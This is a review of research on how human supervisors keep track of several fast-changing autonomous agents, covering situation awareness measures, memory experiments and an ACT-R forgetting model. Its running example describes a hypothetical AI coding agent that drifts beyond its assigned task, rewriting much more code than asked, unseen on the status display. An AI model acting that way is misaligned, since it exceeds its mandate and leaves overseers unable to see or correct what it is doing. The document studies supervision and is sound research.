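# How well people keep track of many autonomous agents whose states change quickly

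## What a supervisor needs to know about each agent, and how that knowledge is measured

In supervisory control, a person gives a machine a goal, lets it work alone for a while, and checks on it, stepping in when something needs to change. This person, the supervisor, watches one or more agents and can redirect or stop them. An agent is any system that acts on its own for a stretch of time, such as a vehicle, a robot or an AI program that uses tools. Supervising one slow agent is easy enough, but when there are several and they change quickly, the supervisor can look at only one at a time, and what they remember about the others goes out of date.

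A hypothetical case shows what a supervisor needs to know about each agent. A software engineer at an online shop supervises six coding agents, AI programs that read the shop's code, edit files and run tests without help. The engineer's screen shows each agent's task and a one-word status in a separate row.

| Agent | Task | What is really happening | Status on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move customer records to a new database | It has asked whether it may delete an old table, and waits for an answer | Waiting |
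| 2 | Repair a failing payment test | It is stuck, and has tried the same repair nine times | Running |
| 3 | Correct the date printed on invoices | It has drifted, and is rewriting all the code that handles dates | Running |
| 4 | Write help pages for the search function | On course | Running |
| 5 | Add a gift-card option | On course, in some of the files that agent 3 is changing | Running |
| 6 | Update outdated software libraries, one by one | On course | Running |

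Three agents need the engineer, and only one of the three stands out in the status column.

An agent's state consists of the facts about it that matter to its supervisor at that moment: its task, progress, plan and mode, what it has permission to do, and whether it is stuck. For AI systems, *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams*, a chapter in a 2022 report by the US National Academies, adds how confident the system is, whether its underlying data are valid, and what it will do next. The chapter also says people now have more to keep up with because jobs can pass back and forth between person and machine during the work. With older automation, the split of work was fairly fixed, so an operator could learn it once. Now the operator has to keep track of who is doing which job as the split changes.

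The National Academies describe a person as "on the loop" when the agents they supervise work too fast for anyone to follow. A person on the loop can switch the automation off or change how it behaves, but isn't expected to catch an error before it happens. The engineer is partly in this position, since no one reads every line six agents write as they write it.

### Situation awareness and its three levels

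Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call a supervisor's current picture of the agents "situation awareness". Most use a definition that Mica Endsley developed in research on fighter aircraft. She restates it in Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, the proceedings of a 1993 conference. The definition has three levels, each of which builds on the one before. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within a span of time and space, level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

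At the level of perception, the engineer knows that agent 1's row reads "waiting", that agent 2's latest test failed and that agent 3 has changed 41 files. Comprehension means relating those facts to the engineer's goals. Agent 1's database move will stay stopped until somebody answers. Nine failures with the same error message mean that agent 2 is making no progress, and 41 files is far too many for fixing one wrong date. Projection means predicting what will happen next. Agent 2 will keep spending money on attempts that fail, and agent 3's rewrite will soon conflict with agent 5's work on gift cards.

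A beginner and an expert may well perceive the same things when they read the same rows, but Endsley expects the beginner to fall short at comprehension because he or she has less experience to relate the facts to. She also points out that awareness takes time to build, because some facts are about change. To tell whether agent 2 is stuck or busy, the engineer has to have seen it earlier or read its history.

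Awareness is treated separately from the decisions that follow from it because a person can respond correctly to a situation they have misread. Endsley's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988. On her reading of the accident reports, the crew chose the right response to an attacking aircraft but were wrong to believe they faced one. The engineer who leaves agent 2 alone because it seems to be making progress makes the same kind of mistake, with much lower stakes. Better training in decisions would help neither the crew nor the engineer. According to Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, the main limits on awareness are attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about now.

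The three levels describe how deep a supervisor's knowledge goes, but not what it is about. In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley divides awareness by subject into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, describes these as awareness of the work's domain, of the AI system's behaviour and reliability, and of the coordination between people and AI. The engineer's taskwork awareness includes knowing that invoices carry the wrong date and that the accountants need them by four o'clock. Knowing that agent 2 tends to repeat itself when a test is unreliable is agent awareness. Teamwork awareness includes knowing that the engineer has to answer agent 1's question, and that agents 3 and 5 are working in the same files. An engineer can have excellent taskwork awareness but poor agent and teamwork awareness, which is roughly the situation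 of a good programmer who has just started to delegate.

Endsley's paper also distinguishes transparency from explanation, which designers tend to lump together. Transparency means showing what the system is doing now and will do next, which directly supports awareness. Explanations mostly cover what the system has already done, and they help a person build a mental model, the longer-lasting understanding of how the system works. Chen and co-workers proposed a transparency scheme in 2014 that closely follows the three levels of awareness. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme as having the agent show its goals and actions, then its reasoning, then what the person should expect to happen. The engineer's status column shows only a small part of the agent's goals and actions.

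### Three ways to be wrong about an agent

A wrong belief about an agent can arise in three ways, and they look the same from outside.

In a previous-state error, the supervisor reports an earlier value of something despite having seen the newer one. For example, agent 6 is updating the image library at 10:05, and at 10:10 the engineer sees that it has moved on to the payments library. When a colleague asks at 10:15 which library agent 6 is updating, the engineer says the image library. The remedy is a memory aid, such as a list that keeps the latest value in view.

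A stale belief was true when the supervisor last checked the agent but is now false because the agent's state has since changed. The engineer checked agent 1 at 10:12, while it was copying records. A minute later it stopped to ask its question, but at 10:20 the engineer still assumes it is copying. Checking more often would fix this, as would an alert that prompts a check.

A hidden-state error is a wrong belief about something the display never showed. The row for agent 3 reads "correct the date printed on invoices" and "running", so the engineer wrongly believes that it is correcting the date. Only a better display would help, because rereading the row, however often, would not reveal the error.

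These types of error overlap slightly. If the engineer looks at agent 6's new value without taking it in, the error is closer to a stale belief than to a failure of memory. If agent 2's nine attempts are in a log one click away, its trouble is hidden in the list but visible in the log. To sort errors properly, a researcher needs a record of what the screen showed and where the person looked at each moment. The sorting matters for design, and it matches causes that researchers already recognise. Another chapter of the same report, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), traces low awareness among people who monitor automation partly to lapses in monitoring, vigilance and trust, and partly to poor feedback and low transparency. Lapses in monitoring produce stale beliefs, and poor feedback produces hidden-state errors.

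### How researchers measure awareness

In Endsley's own technique, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays. The person answers a quick series of questions about the current situation, and the experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's data. One question for the engineer might be "Which of the six agents are waiting for an answer from you?" The questions cover all three levels and nearly everything the person ought to know, so nobody can do well by watching only one display. Before the experiment, somebody has to work out what the person ought to know, which is a substantial job.

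With this method, the person may forget answers while working through the questions, and the interruption may change how they perform afterwards. Endsley reports an experiment on each problem in the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues.

For the first, she had twelve former military fighter pilots, in two teams of six, fly fifteen simulated air battles of two aircraft against four. Each battle stopped once, at a random point. Every pilot then answered the questions in random order, which gave about 90 answers per question at different delays. For each of the ten questions she could score, she checked whether errors grew with the time since the stop. None of the ten trends differed significantly from zero, over delays of up to five or six minutes. In laboratory tasks without rehearsal, short-term memory lasts only about half a minute.

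The flat trend means that late answers were about as good as early ones, but it does not show how good either were. Endsley cautions that the pilots were experts and spent the whole pause answering questions about the battle. Most importantly, nothing moved during the pause, so the experiment shows that people can remember a frozen picture but does not test whether they can keep track of changing values.

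The second experiment used 25 pilots in five teams and 120 battles. The simulation stopped one to three times in 90 of the battles, for 30 seconds, one minute or two minutes, and ran without stopping in the other 30. The number of aircraft shot down on either side did not differ significantly between battles with and without stops, and it did not depend on the number or length of the stops. Some pilots could not remember whether there had been a stop. However, kills and losses are coarse measures, and both sides paused together, so any harm to performance could have cancelled out. Endsley answers that a later study against computer-controlled opponents also found no effect. Even so, she advises researchers to include some trials without stops as a check.

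Researchers can also ask questions while the task runs, such as "Has agent 2 made progress since you last looked?" The engineer can answer at the keyboard without a freeze. Endsley objects that such questions direct people's attention to whatever they mention, in this case agent 2, and add work when people are busiest. She also distrusts response time as a measure, because a slow reply may only mean that the person was dealing with something more urgent. Asking about the whole session at the end avoids the disturbance but loses detail, because people forget their earlier misunderstandings once they learn what was really happening.

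Self-rating is cheaper than any of these. The best-known scale is SART, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, which Taylor and Selcon of the Royal Air Force's aviation medicine institute describe in the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues. A sample question would be: "How well did you understand what the six agents were doing, from 1 to 7?" People also rate how much attention the situation demanded and how much they had to give. The three ratings combine into one score:

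SA = U − (D − S)

The SART score is U − (D − S), where U is understanding, D is the demand on attention and S is the supply of it. If the engineer rates understanding 5, demand 6 and supply 4, the score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. If demand falls to 2 on a quiet afternoon, the score rises to 7, although the engineer understands the agents no better. Taylor and Selcon called the formula an initial working hypothesis and were unsure whether the three ratings should be combined into one number. Endsley notes that SART scores correlate with performance, but that the workload part may account for the correlation.

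A deeper problem with all self-ratings is that people can't report what they don't know they are missing. The engineer who is sure that agent 3 is fixing a date will rate their understanding highly even if they are wrong, and Endsley suspects that such ratings mostly measure confidence. Ratings made after an event are also influenced by how it went. A re-analysis of one air-combat study found that pilots' ratings of their own awareness closely tracked their results. Hildebrandt cites research on accidents in which the operators often had not noticed that their awareness was slipping. Self-rating is therefore close to useless for detecting hidden-state errors, though it may still indicate how a system feels to use.

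In the last approach, the researcher uses eye-tracking data and logs instead of questioning the supervisor, checking, for example, whether the engineer looked at agent 1's row after it changed to "waiting" and how long the reply took. This disturbs the work very little. It is also the natural way to tell a stale belief from a previous-state error, since only gaze data show whether the new value came into view. But people can look at something without taking it in, and eye trackers miss what people pick up from the edge of vision. Behaviour is ambiguous too. Endsley gives the example of an aircraft that vanishes from a pilot's radar. The pilot may notice at once and do nothing, expecting it to return on the next sweep, or worry about it silently, or leave it until other tasks are done. Similarly, an engineer who takes ten minutes to answer agent 1 may have missed the question, or may have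 read it immediately and decided to deal with agent 2 first.

These methods have mostly been used with vehicles and in hospitals. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found 2,860 empirical studies, and the largest groups were driving (600), health care (572) and aviation (428). In aviation, the main methods were asking questions while the task was paused, asking questions in real time, and having participants rate their own awareness after the trial.

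SAGAT could in principle be used with coding agents, since pausing six of them and blanking a screen is no harder than pausing a flight simulator. Scoring the answers is harder, because a simulator stores every aircraft's altitude, while whether agent 3 has "drifted" is a judgement on which two competent engineers might disagree. Even in Endsley's first experiment, she could score only ten of the 26 questions against the simulator. The simulator lacked the data for eleven, and the other five could be settled only by opinion. With AI agents, the share that rests on opinion would probably be larger, and it would include the most important questions.

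### Disputes over the concept

Researchers have long complained that situation awareness is vaguely defined. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, told the 1993 conference that colleagues had defined it as knowledge, as a skill and even as a "sixth sense". He also disliked scoring a person's picture of the situation against the experimenter's, because the experimenter chooses which facts count and assumes they are indisputable. In *Let's put a person back into Cyber-Physical-Social research*, Teichmann, Kaugerand and colleagues (2025) still find no unified definition, although Endsley's is by far the most widespread.

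A more serious criticism is that the concept of situation awareness is circular. Investigators might infer from a bad decision that the person had lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the decision. Used this way, the concept explains nothing and no evidence could count against it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness separately, before the outcome is known, and then testing whether it predicts the outcome. SAGAT allows them to do so, and the National Academies cite a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance.

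That evidence is weaker than it sounds. Critics pointed out that the meta-analysis included only positive, statistically significant correlations. The rationale was that not every measure of awareness is relevant to performance, but selecting results this way was bound to show that awareness predicts performance. Average effects were smaller in an analysis without that filter. Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by scoring the engineer's answers before seeing how the afternoon turned out, but how strongly those scores predict performance is much less certain. Endsley herself claims only that good awareness raises the odds of good performance, without guaranteeing it.

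Other critics, notably Stanton and Salmon, think that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, machines and displays, and that researchers have been wrong to look for it in individuals. Gao and colleagues explain that, on this view, team members hold different but compatible information and pass each other what each one needs. Their own paper treats awareness as a property of both individuals and the system. Teichmann and colleagues report that researchers have not reached agreement.

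The National Academies use Endsley's definition of team awareness, under which every member must have the awareness that his or her own responsibilities require, even if somebody else already has it. Agent 1's question is in the system as soon as the agent writes it, but the database move stays stopped until the engineer, the only one who can answer, knows about it. For decisions about when to step in, the thing to measure is therefore still what the supervisor knows.

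The critics are right, though, that a low score on a freeze test such as SAGAT doesn't always mean poor supervision, because the test blanks the screen. An engineer who leaves six statuses on the display and looks when one is needed will score worse than an engineer who has memorised them, but may supervise just as well. Poor recall does little harm as long as the display shows the fact and something prompts the supervisor to look when it matters. Neither condition holds for Agent 3, because its drift doesn't appear in the list and nothing prompts the engineer to open the files it has changed.

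## Experiments on remembering the current values of several changing things

Endsley's fighter pilots could describe an air battle several minutes after it froze, but nothing in it changed while they answered. Psychologists have studied the harder case, in which the facts keep changing, since Yntema and Mueser introduced the "keeping track" task in 1960. As *Memory for Continually Changing Information* (Schoppek, 2000) describes the task, the subject sees a series of short messages, each giving an object a value, such as "tanker, five firefighters". A later message about the same fact replaces the earlier value. Every so often, the experimenter interrupts and asks for one of the current values.

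Yntema and Mueser found that people remembered less when they followed one attribute of many objects than when they followed many attributes of one object. An attribute is a kind of fact, such as location or speed. For the engineer with six coding agents, following one attribute of many objects would be like following the one-word status of every agent. Following many attributes of one object would be like following agent 1's current table, error count and running cost.

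The usual explanation is interference, the loss of accuracy that occurs when similar items compete in memory. If only one of the facts is a sum of money, the engineer who remembers "$14" can tell what it refers to. But "waiting" could describe any of the six agents, so the engineer also has to remember which agent it described.

### Yntema's rules for designers

In *Keeping Track of Several Things at Once* (1963), Yntema drew three rules from a series of such experiments. No two variables should share any possible states. A few variables with many possible states are better than many variables with few. A variable should change state no more often than necessary.

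Agent 6's row on the engineer's screen would follow the first rule if it named the library being updated, because no other agent would ever show "payments library". To follow the second rule, the screen could replace separate yes-or-no columns for waiting, permission and risk with one field that reads "waiting for permission to delete a table". A row that switches between "editing" and "testing" every twenty seconds would go against the third rule. The second and third rules conflict slightly, because the combined field changes whenever any of the separate columns would have changed.

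Yntema also concluded that people can hold little random information of this kind, and that a regular sequence of states doesn't help much. Knowing that an agent always plans, edits, tests and starts again doesn't tell the engineer which step it has reached, and after a few rounds every step has been current and out of date several times. Orderly relations between the present states of different variables could help a great deal, at least in the extreme cases that Yntema considered. If agent 5 can run only while agent 3 is paused, an engineer who remembers that agent 5 is running can work out that agent 3 is paused.

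### Venturino's fire engines

In 1997, Venturino pointed out that the subjects in the original comparison who followed one attribute also had many objects to follow, so either the similar values or the number of objects could have made the task harder. His experiment, which Schoppek describes in detail, varied these two factors separately. It used six named fire engines and six attributes, each with six possible values. Venturino randomly assigned 100 subjects to four conditions.

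| | Different attributes | Same attribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Several engines** | A different fact about each engine, such as the pumper's number of firefighters and the tanker's location | The same fact about every engine, such as its number of firefighters |
| **One engine** | Several different facts about the engine | One fact about the engine, with its last two, four or six values |

Each participant tracked two values in the first session, then four and six values two days later. Each block began with a set of starting values, followed by 75 to 105 updates, one every seven seconds. A question came after every five to seven updates, for a total of fifteen questions. People had more practice by the time they tracked four and six values, so lack of practice can't explain why they did worse with those than with two.

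Whether the values shared an attribute accounted for 15% of the variance in accuracy, and whether they belonged to one engine or several accounted for only 1%. Accuracy also fell as the number of values rose, and it fell much more steeply when the values shared an attribute. When the attributes differed, spreading the values over several engines did not significantly affect accuracy.

When the attribute was the same, extra load hurt performance more with several engines than with one. This comparison is hard to interpret because one engine with one attribute has only one current value, so Venturino had to ask about the engine's recent history instead, which is a different task.

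People who had more values to follow in this experiment also had to remember each one for longer. If each update picks one of the values at random, a value lasts 14 seconds on average when there are two to follow and 42 seconds when there are six. Some of the decline could therefore come from the age of the memories rather than the number of values. But age alone can't explain why, with several engines, the decline was much steeper when the values shared an attribute, because the values aged at the same rate whether or not they did.

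People who followed one attribute did worse than Venturino would have expected if the values had stayed fixed, so he suspected that people have a separate, smaller memory capacity for changing information. Schoppek disagreed after reproducing most of the pattern with a mathematical model of ordinary forgetting and interference.

### Why a quick answer may be out of date

In Venturino's experiment, 44% of errors were previous-state errors, in which people gave the previous value. If people had guessed among the five wrong values, only about 20% of errors would have matched the previous value.

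Previous-state errors also came faster than other errors. Subjects took an average of 4.58 seconds when they gave the previous value and 5.30 seconds when they made other errors. This is likely because they remembered seeing the previous value with that engine, and they may have silently repeated it several times before the update. Subjects who made other errors may have been searching or guessing. The comparison covers only errors, so it doesn't show that outdated answers come faster than correct ones.

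How easily an answer comes to mind reflects how well a person learned it, so a fast, fluent answer isn't evidence that the information is current. Suppose a colleague asks an engineer which library agent 6 is updating. An engineer who can't remember will check the screen, but one who immediately thinks of the image library has no reason to check, even though the agent has moved on to payments.

Venturino's subjects saw every change, one at a time, with nothing else to do, so the task couldn't produce stale beliefs or hidden-state errors. It measures how much people forget when they are paying close attention. A supervisor who is also reading code and answering messages would probably make more previous-state errors, and would make the other two kinds as well.

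If similar values compete in memory, anything that distinguishes them should help, including their position on the display. Hess, Detweiler and Ellis tested this in 1999 with the same kind of task. Schoppek reports that people did better when each attribute had its own place on the display than when all the values appeared in one spot. This is a reason to keep each agent in a fixed row. If a list moves the most recently active agent to the top, people can no longer rely on position, because an agent's place changes along with its status.

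### Whether people bother to update

Laboratory subjects try to follow every change because the experimenter asks them to. Supervisors have some choice, and may decide the effort isn't worth it. Neth, Sims and colleagues studied that choice with a card game in *You Can't Play Straight TRACS and Win* (2004).

TRACS, which Kevin Burns designed as a research tool, uses a deck of 24 cards. The back of each card shows one of three shapes, and the front shows the same shape in red or blue. One shape starts with six red cards and two blue, another with four of each, and the third with two red and six blue. On each of eleven turns, the player sees one card face up and two face down, and picks the face-down card that seems more likely to match the colour of the first, scoring a hit if it does. The odds change as cards leave the deck, so a careful player would keep six running counts.

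Burns found that players' estimates leaned towards the make-up of the full deck, as if they had ignored some of the cards already played. He concluded that people could not update their estimates continuously without aids. Neth and colleagues suspected instead that the players had seen no point in updating. They simulated 10,000 games with players who made no arithmetic mistakes. Players who knew only the starting deck averaged 6.57 hits a game, and those who remembered every card averaged 6.79. Perfect memory added only about 0.2 hits a game because luck settled so many turns. For instance, when both face-down cards have the same shape, the player can only guess.

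The researchers then changed the game so that the face-down cards always had different odds and the card with the better odds always won. A simulated player that never updated averaged 8.2 hits, and one that always updated averaged 10.8. Twenty-five undergraduates played ten games each and averaged 9.3. All but three beat 8.2, and scores rose from about 8.8 in the early games to 9.7 in the later ones. People do update when it improves their score, but on average these players gained only about two-fifths of the extra hits that perfect updating would have given them.

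Neth and colleagues point out that they also asked players to type in the number of red and blue cards left for each shape on every turn, which may have prompted the players to count. Some of the improvement over Burns's players could have come from these questions instead of the rewards. The values in this game were easier to follow than Venturino's because each count could only go down, one card at a time.

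Besides typing their counts, players marked the odds of each card being red or blue on a sliding scale. Odds calculated from the typed counts were off by 8.0 percentage points on average, while the odds players marked were off by 12.6, even though their counts were still on the screen just above the scale. Players therefore remembered the cards better than the odds they marked suggested. A researcher who asks the engineer how likely agent 2 is to finish by four o'clock may likewise underestimate what the engineer remembers about agent 2.

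In the original game, the starting deck was a good enough guide. Similarly, if the engineer's agents finish without trouble on most days, it takes no effort to assume that each is still running and on course, and the assumption will usually be right. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the exceptions are, and one deleted table could be worse than weeks of careful checking.

### Remembering the values in a program

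Programmers also have to remember changing values when they work through code in their heads. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) began by measuring how many variables people could remember when they had nothing else to do. Fifteen people who knew basic Python saw ten lines such as "x = 4", one at a time for two seconds each, and then had to give the value of every variable in a random order. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the names were letters and 7.2 when the names were common nouns, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Individuals varied widely, and five of the fifteen averaged nine or more with both kinds of name.

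In the second experiment, participants had to calculate the value of each new variable. Each line of a program defined a variable from earlier ones, as in "b = t + x", and disappeared once the participant typed an answer. Participants made their first mistake at line 7.9 on average, which Crichton and colleagues translate into a capacity of about six variables. The difference from the first experiment was again not significant.

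Of the 101 mistakes, 53 were consistent with a swap, meaning that the participant's answer would have been right if one variable had held another's value. The other 48 counted as calculation errors. Swaps tended to occur later in the program than calculation errors (median line 7 versus line 3.5), when there were more variables to confuse. This agrees with the interference account, since people seemed to remember the values but attach them to the wrong names.

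However, the sorting method probably exaggerates the pattern. A participant who adds wrongly may happen to give a number that a swap would also have produced, and this will happen more often when there are more variables.

The figure of about seven variables doesn't tell us how many changing agents a person can follow, because each variable in these programs received its value once and kept it. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a value may cause different kinds of interference, and the previous-state errors Venturino reported are a likely example.

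Their third experiment is relevant to supervisors who look things up instead of remembering them. The whole program stayed on the screen, but each line was blurred until the participant pointed the mouse at it. In 55% of trials, people started at the bottom and looked up values as they needed them. In the rest, they worked down from the top. Those who looked values up as needed returned to each line 1.37 more times on average. Crichton and colleagues interpret these returns as signs that people forgot the calculation they were doing while they went to find a value for it. Some returns may have been deliberate checks, and the difference between the two strategies disappeared in a fourth experiment, which used programs made of functions. But a supervisor who relies on the screen still has to remember why they opened a particular agent's log.

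### Six agents that report in the same words

The engineer's status column uses the same words, "running", "waiting" and "done", for every agent, so the engineer has to track one shared attribute across several objects. Venturino's subjects lost accuracy fastest in this arrangement as the load grew. Yntema's first rule suggests giving each agent its own wording.

| Agent | Shared wording | Wording of its own |
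|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting | Asking to delete the old customer table |
| 2 | Running | Payment test, ninth attempt |
| 3 | Running | Invoice dates, 41 files changed |
| 4 | Running | Writing the help page on search filters |
| 5 | Running | Building the gift-card checkout |
| 6 | Running | Updating the payments library |

An engineer who remembers "ninth attempt" is very unlikely to associate it with the help pages. The specific wording also shows that agents 2 and 3 need attention, but this separate benefit comes from displaying more information.

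Using the same status words for every agent doesn't always make their states hard to remember. When five agents are running and one is waiting, the engineer needs to remember only the exception. Remembering is harder when the column is mixed, say with two agents waiting, two running and two done, and the same words keep appearing in different rows. Shared words are also quicker to scan, since the engineer can look down the column for "waiting". Each row could show both a shared word for searching and a specific one for remembering.

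Specific wording would make it easier to tell agents apart, but would help less in telling an agent's current state from its earlier ones. "Updating the image library" and "updating the payments library" both describe agent 6, and neither phrase shows which came later. A count such as "library 7 of 12" might help, because an engineer who remembers both a six and a seven can tell that the seven is more recent. But Yntema found that regular sequences help little, which is a reason to test counts before relying on them.

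### What arbitrary values leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately removed most of what an expert would use. In Venturino's task, the number of firefighters on a fire engine changed for no reason. Crichton and colleagues avoided pairs such as a variable called "greeting" with the value "Hello", because the meaning would have made the value easier to remember. This lets researchers study memory without the help of prior knowledge, but it also means the scores can't be used to set a limit on how many agents an experienced supervisor can follow.

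An engineer who has moved many databases knows that the copying comes first, that checking takes about twenty minutes, and that nobody deletes the old table before the checks pass, so he or she can work out much of agent 1's state from the time of day. Theories of tracking include a role for this kind of knowledge. *The Predictive utility of the model of multiple identity tracking*, a study of air traffic control, describes a model in which people can take in the locations of four or five moving objects at once but have to identify them one at a time. While they identify one object, they become less accurate about where the others are, especially if the others are moving fast. In this model, long-term memory makes familiar objects easier to track, so an engineer should find it easier to follow six agents doing familiar jobs than six doing new ones.

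The laboratory tasks also can't show when expertise misleads. Experts can infer an agent's state from how such jobs normally go, which works as long as the agent is behaving normally. Agent 2 should have repaired its test an hour ago, and an experienced engineer might assume that it has, while a beginner with no such expectation might be more inclined to check.

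## Models of rehearsal and forgetting that predict which states will be misremembered

Schoppek wanted to explain Venturino's scores without assuming a separate memory for changing information, so he needed a formula for how strong a memory is at a given moment. He took one from ACT-R, John Anderson and his colleagues' theory of human thought, which is precise enough to run as a computer program.

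### The strength of a memory in ACT-R

In ACT-R, "activation" is the strength of a memory. The higher a memory's activation, the more quickly and reliably a person retrieves it. Dimov (2016), in *Connections between ACT-R's declarative memory system and Minerva2*, describes activation as the sum of three parts. The first, base-level activation, depends on how often and how recently the person has used the memory. The second comes from context, because seeing or thinking of something related makes a memory easier to retrieve. The third is random noise.

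The equation for base-level activation is:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here n is the number of times the person has used the memory, t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each use, and d is the rate of decay, which modellers usually set to 0.5. A use can be seeing the fact, recalling it or silently repeating it. When d is 0.5, each use adds one divided by the square root of its age in seconds.

Suppose the engineer has noticed that agent 6 is now updating the payments library, and has thought about it 36, 9 and 4 seconds ago. The three uses contribute 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 1, so the activation, which is the logarithm of the sum, is 0. If the engineer doesn't think of it again for a minute, the sum drops to about 0.35 and the activation to about −1.06. Forgetting in ACT-R is fast at first and then slow, so in that minute the most recent use loses three-quarters of its contribution,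 while the oldest loses less than half.

In the theory, activation also estimates how likely the person is to need the memory. The sum inside the logarithm represents the odds of needing it, so a sum of 1 means an even chance and 0.35 means about 26%. Schoppek also treats these as the odds of retrieving the memory. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial from outside the field, criticizes writers on ACT-R for using terms such as "log odds" without proving that the quantity equals what the name implies. Schoppek's probabilities depend on interpreting the sum as odds, so they are best judged by how well they fit people's answers.

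The full equation needs the time of every use, which nobody knows for silent rehearsal. Modellers therefore often assume that the uses are evenly spaced over the memory's lifetime, L seconds. Dimov derives the result by placing a use every L/n seconds and replacing the sum with an integral. With d at 0.5, this gives the version that Schoppek used:

odds = 2n/√L

For the engineer's three uses over 36 seconds, the shortcut gives 6/6 = 1, which happens to match the full equation. A minute later, the shortcut gives 0.61 and the full equation gives 0.35. The shortcut is too high because it treats the three uses as spread over the whole 96 seconds, when all of them came early. Dimov shows that random irregularities in spacing tend to cancel out, but the bunching here isn't random.

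### Schoppek's model step by step

Schoppek assumes that every update leaves its own memory, even when it replaces an earlier value, and that the person rehearses each new value n times. Altmann and Gray (1998) had found evidence for the first assumption in *Pervasive Episodic Memory*, where people seemed to store many separate events even when the task didn't require it.

Venturino's updates came every seven seconds, so a value that arrived i updates ago is about 7i seconds old. Its odds of retrieval are 2n/√(7i), and the probability of retrieval is:

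p = odds/(1 + odds)

Retrieving a value helps only if it is still current. When the task has nc current values and each update replaces one of them at random, any given value survives an update with probability 1 − 1/nc. The newest value is certain to be current, so a value from i updates ago has had i − 1 chances to be replaced. The probability that it is still current is:

q = (1 − 1/nc)^(i − 1)

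When a person tracks four values, a value that arrived four updates ago has a 42% chance of still being current. With six values, the chance is 58%, because each update is less likely to replace that value.

Values interfere with each other only when they share an attribute, such as the number of firefighters. In that case, Schoppek multiplies p by (1/nc + c), where nc is the number of values sharing the attribute and c is a constant between 0 and 0.5 that limits the reduction. Without c, going from two values to six would cut the factor from 1/2 to 1/6.

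To get the expected accuracy, he multiplies q by p for every past update, adds the results and divides by the number of current values:

accuracy = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …)/nc

He divides by nc because exactly nc of those memories are current at any time, and the experimenter may ask about any of them.

The settings that best matched Venturino's data were n = 12 and c = 0.5. With twelve rehearsals, the newest value has odds of 24/√7, or about 9.1, which gives a 90% chance of retrieval. A value that arrived six updates (42 seconds) ago has odds of 3.7 and a 79% chance. Extending the calculation to several fire engines gives the accuracies below. These are predictions from Schoppek's equations, not people's measured scores.

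| Values to follow | Interference factor | Accuracy, different attributes | Accuracy, one shared attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

When the agents have different attributes, accuracy falls only because people have to remember each value for longer. Accuracy falls further when the agents share an attribute, and nearly all of that extra loss comes from interference.

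The 0.54 figure can't safely be extrapolated to the chance that the engineer remembers any one of six one-word statuses. Venturino's facts were arbitrary, changed at fixed intervals and then vanished from the screen, whereas the statuses of the engineer's agents change at irregular intervals and stay on display.

The equations also give odd predictions outside the conditions they were fitted to. If updates came once a minute instead of every seven seconds, the calculated accuracy for six values with different attributes would fall from 0.81 to 0.60, making slow agents harder to follow than fast ones. This might be true of someone who stopped after twelve rehearsals, but an engineer with a minute between updates would probably go over the list again or look at it.

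Studies of other complex tasks have also exposed problems with the underlying theory. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter modelled people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 parts. Without decay, their ACT-R model matched the first four rounds of learning well, but they had to change ACT-R's retention equation before it gave a sensible account of forgetting.

### How much the good fit proves

The model accounted for 89% of the variance in accuracy across Venturino's twelve conditions, with a typical error of seven percentage points. For the conditions with several engines, it accounted for 97%. That is impressive for a model with only two adjustable parameters, although Schoppek fitted both to the same data he used to evaluate it.

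He also checked how much decay contributed by giving every memory the same 85% chance of retrieval, whatever its age. R² dropped to 0.77, but this is weaker evidence for decay than it seems, because the typical error rose only from seven percentage points to eight. If c stays at 0.5, the version without decay predicts 0.85 at every load for different attributes, and 0.85, 0.64 and 0.57 for a shared attribute. By this calculation, the two versions never differ by more than about four percentage points. An experiment with roughly 25 people in each group provides little evidence about a difference that small.

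The best-fitting value of c, 0.5, is also awkward. It is the highest that Schoppek allowed, because anything above it could raise the interference factor above 1. At 0.5, two values that share an attribute don't interfere at all, yet the model still underestimated how well people did with two values. Schoppek suggested that one or two recent values might always be in the focus of attention, where people hardly forget them. He admits that this is similar to Venturino's idea of a different kind of memory, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

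Schoppek thinks that twelve rehearsals is probably too many. His model leaves out the help that people get from cues, so the rehearsals have to make up for it. There are other reasons not to take the number literally:

- Schoppek's formula for p fixes the amount of noise. The usual recall formula, as pyrbit's *ACT-R*, a page of software documentation, gives it, lets the modeller choose both the noise and a threshold that a memory must pass. In those terms, Schoppek has set the noise to 1 and the threshold to 0. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, put the usual range of the noise setting at 0.3 to 0.85. At 0.3, just under five rehearsals would be enough to give a 42-second-old value its 79% chance of retrieval.
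- The number depends on the unit of time. If Schoppek had measured L in minutes, he would have got exactly the same fit with about one and a half rehearsals. Fisher, Houpt and Gunzelmann (2018), in *A Comparison of Approximations for Base-Level Activation in ACT-R*, mention this general problem in a note and credit a reviewer with raising it.
- The shortcut for activation flatters old memories. In Schoppek's account, people rehearse a value only until the next one arrives, so all twelve rehearsals fall within seven seconds. The full equation then gives a 42-second-old value a 66% chance of retrieval, not 79%.

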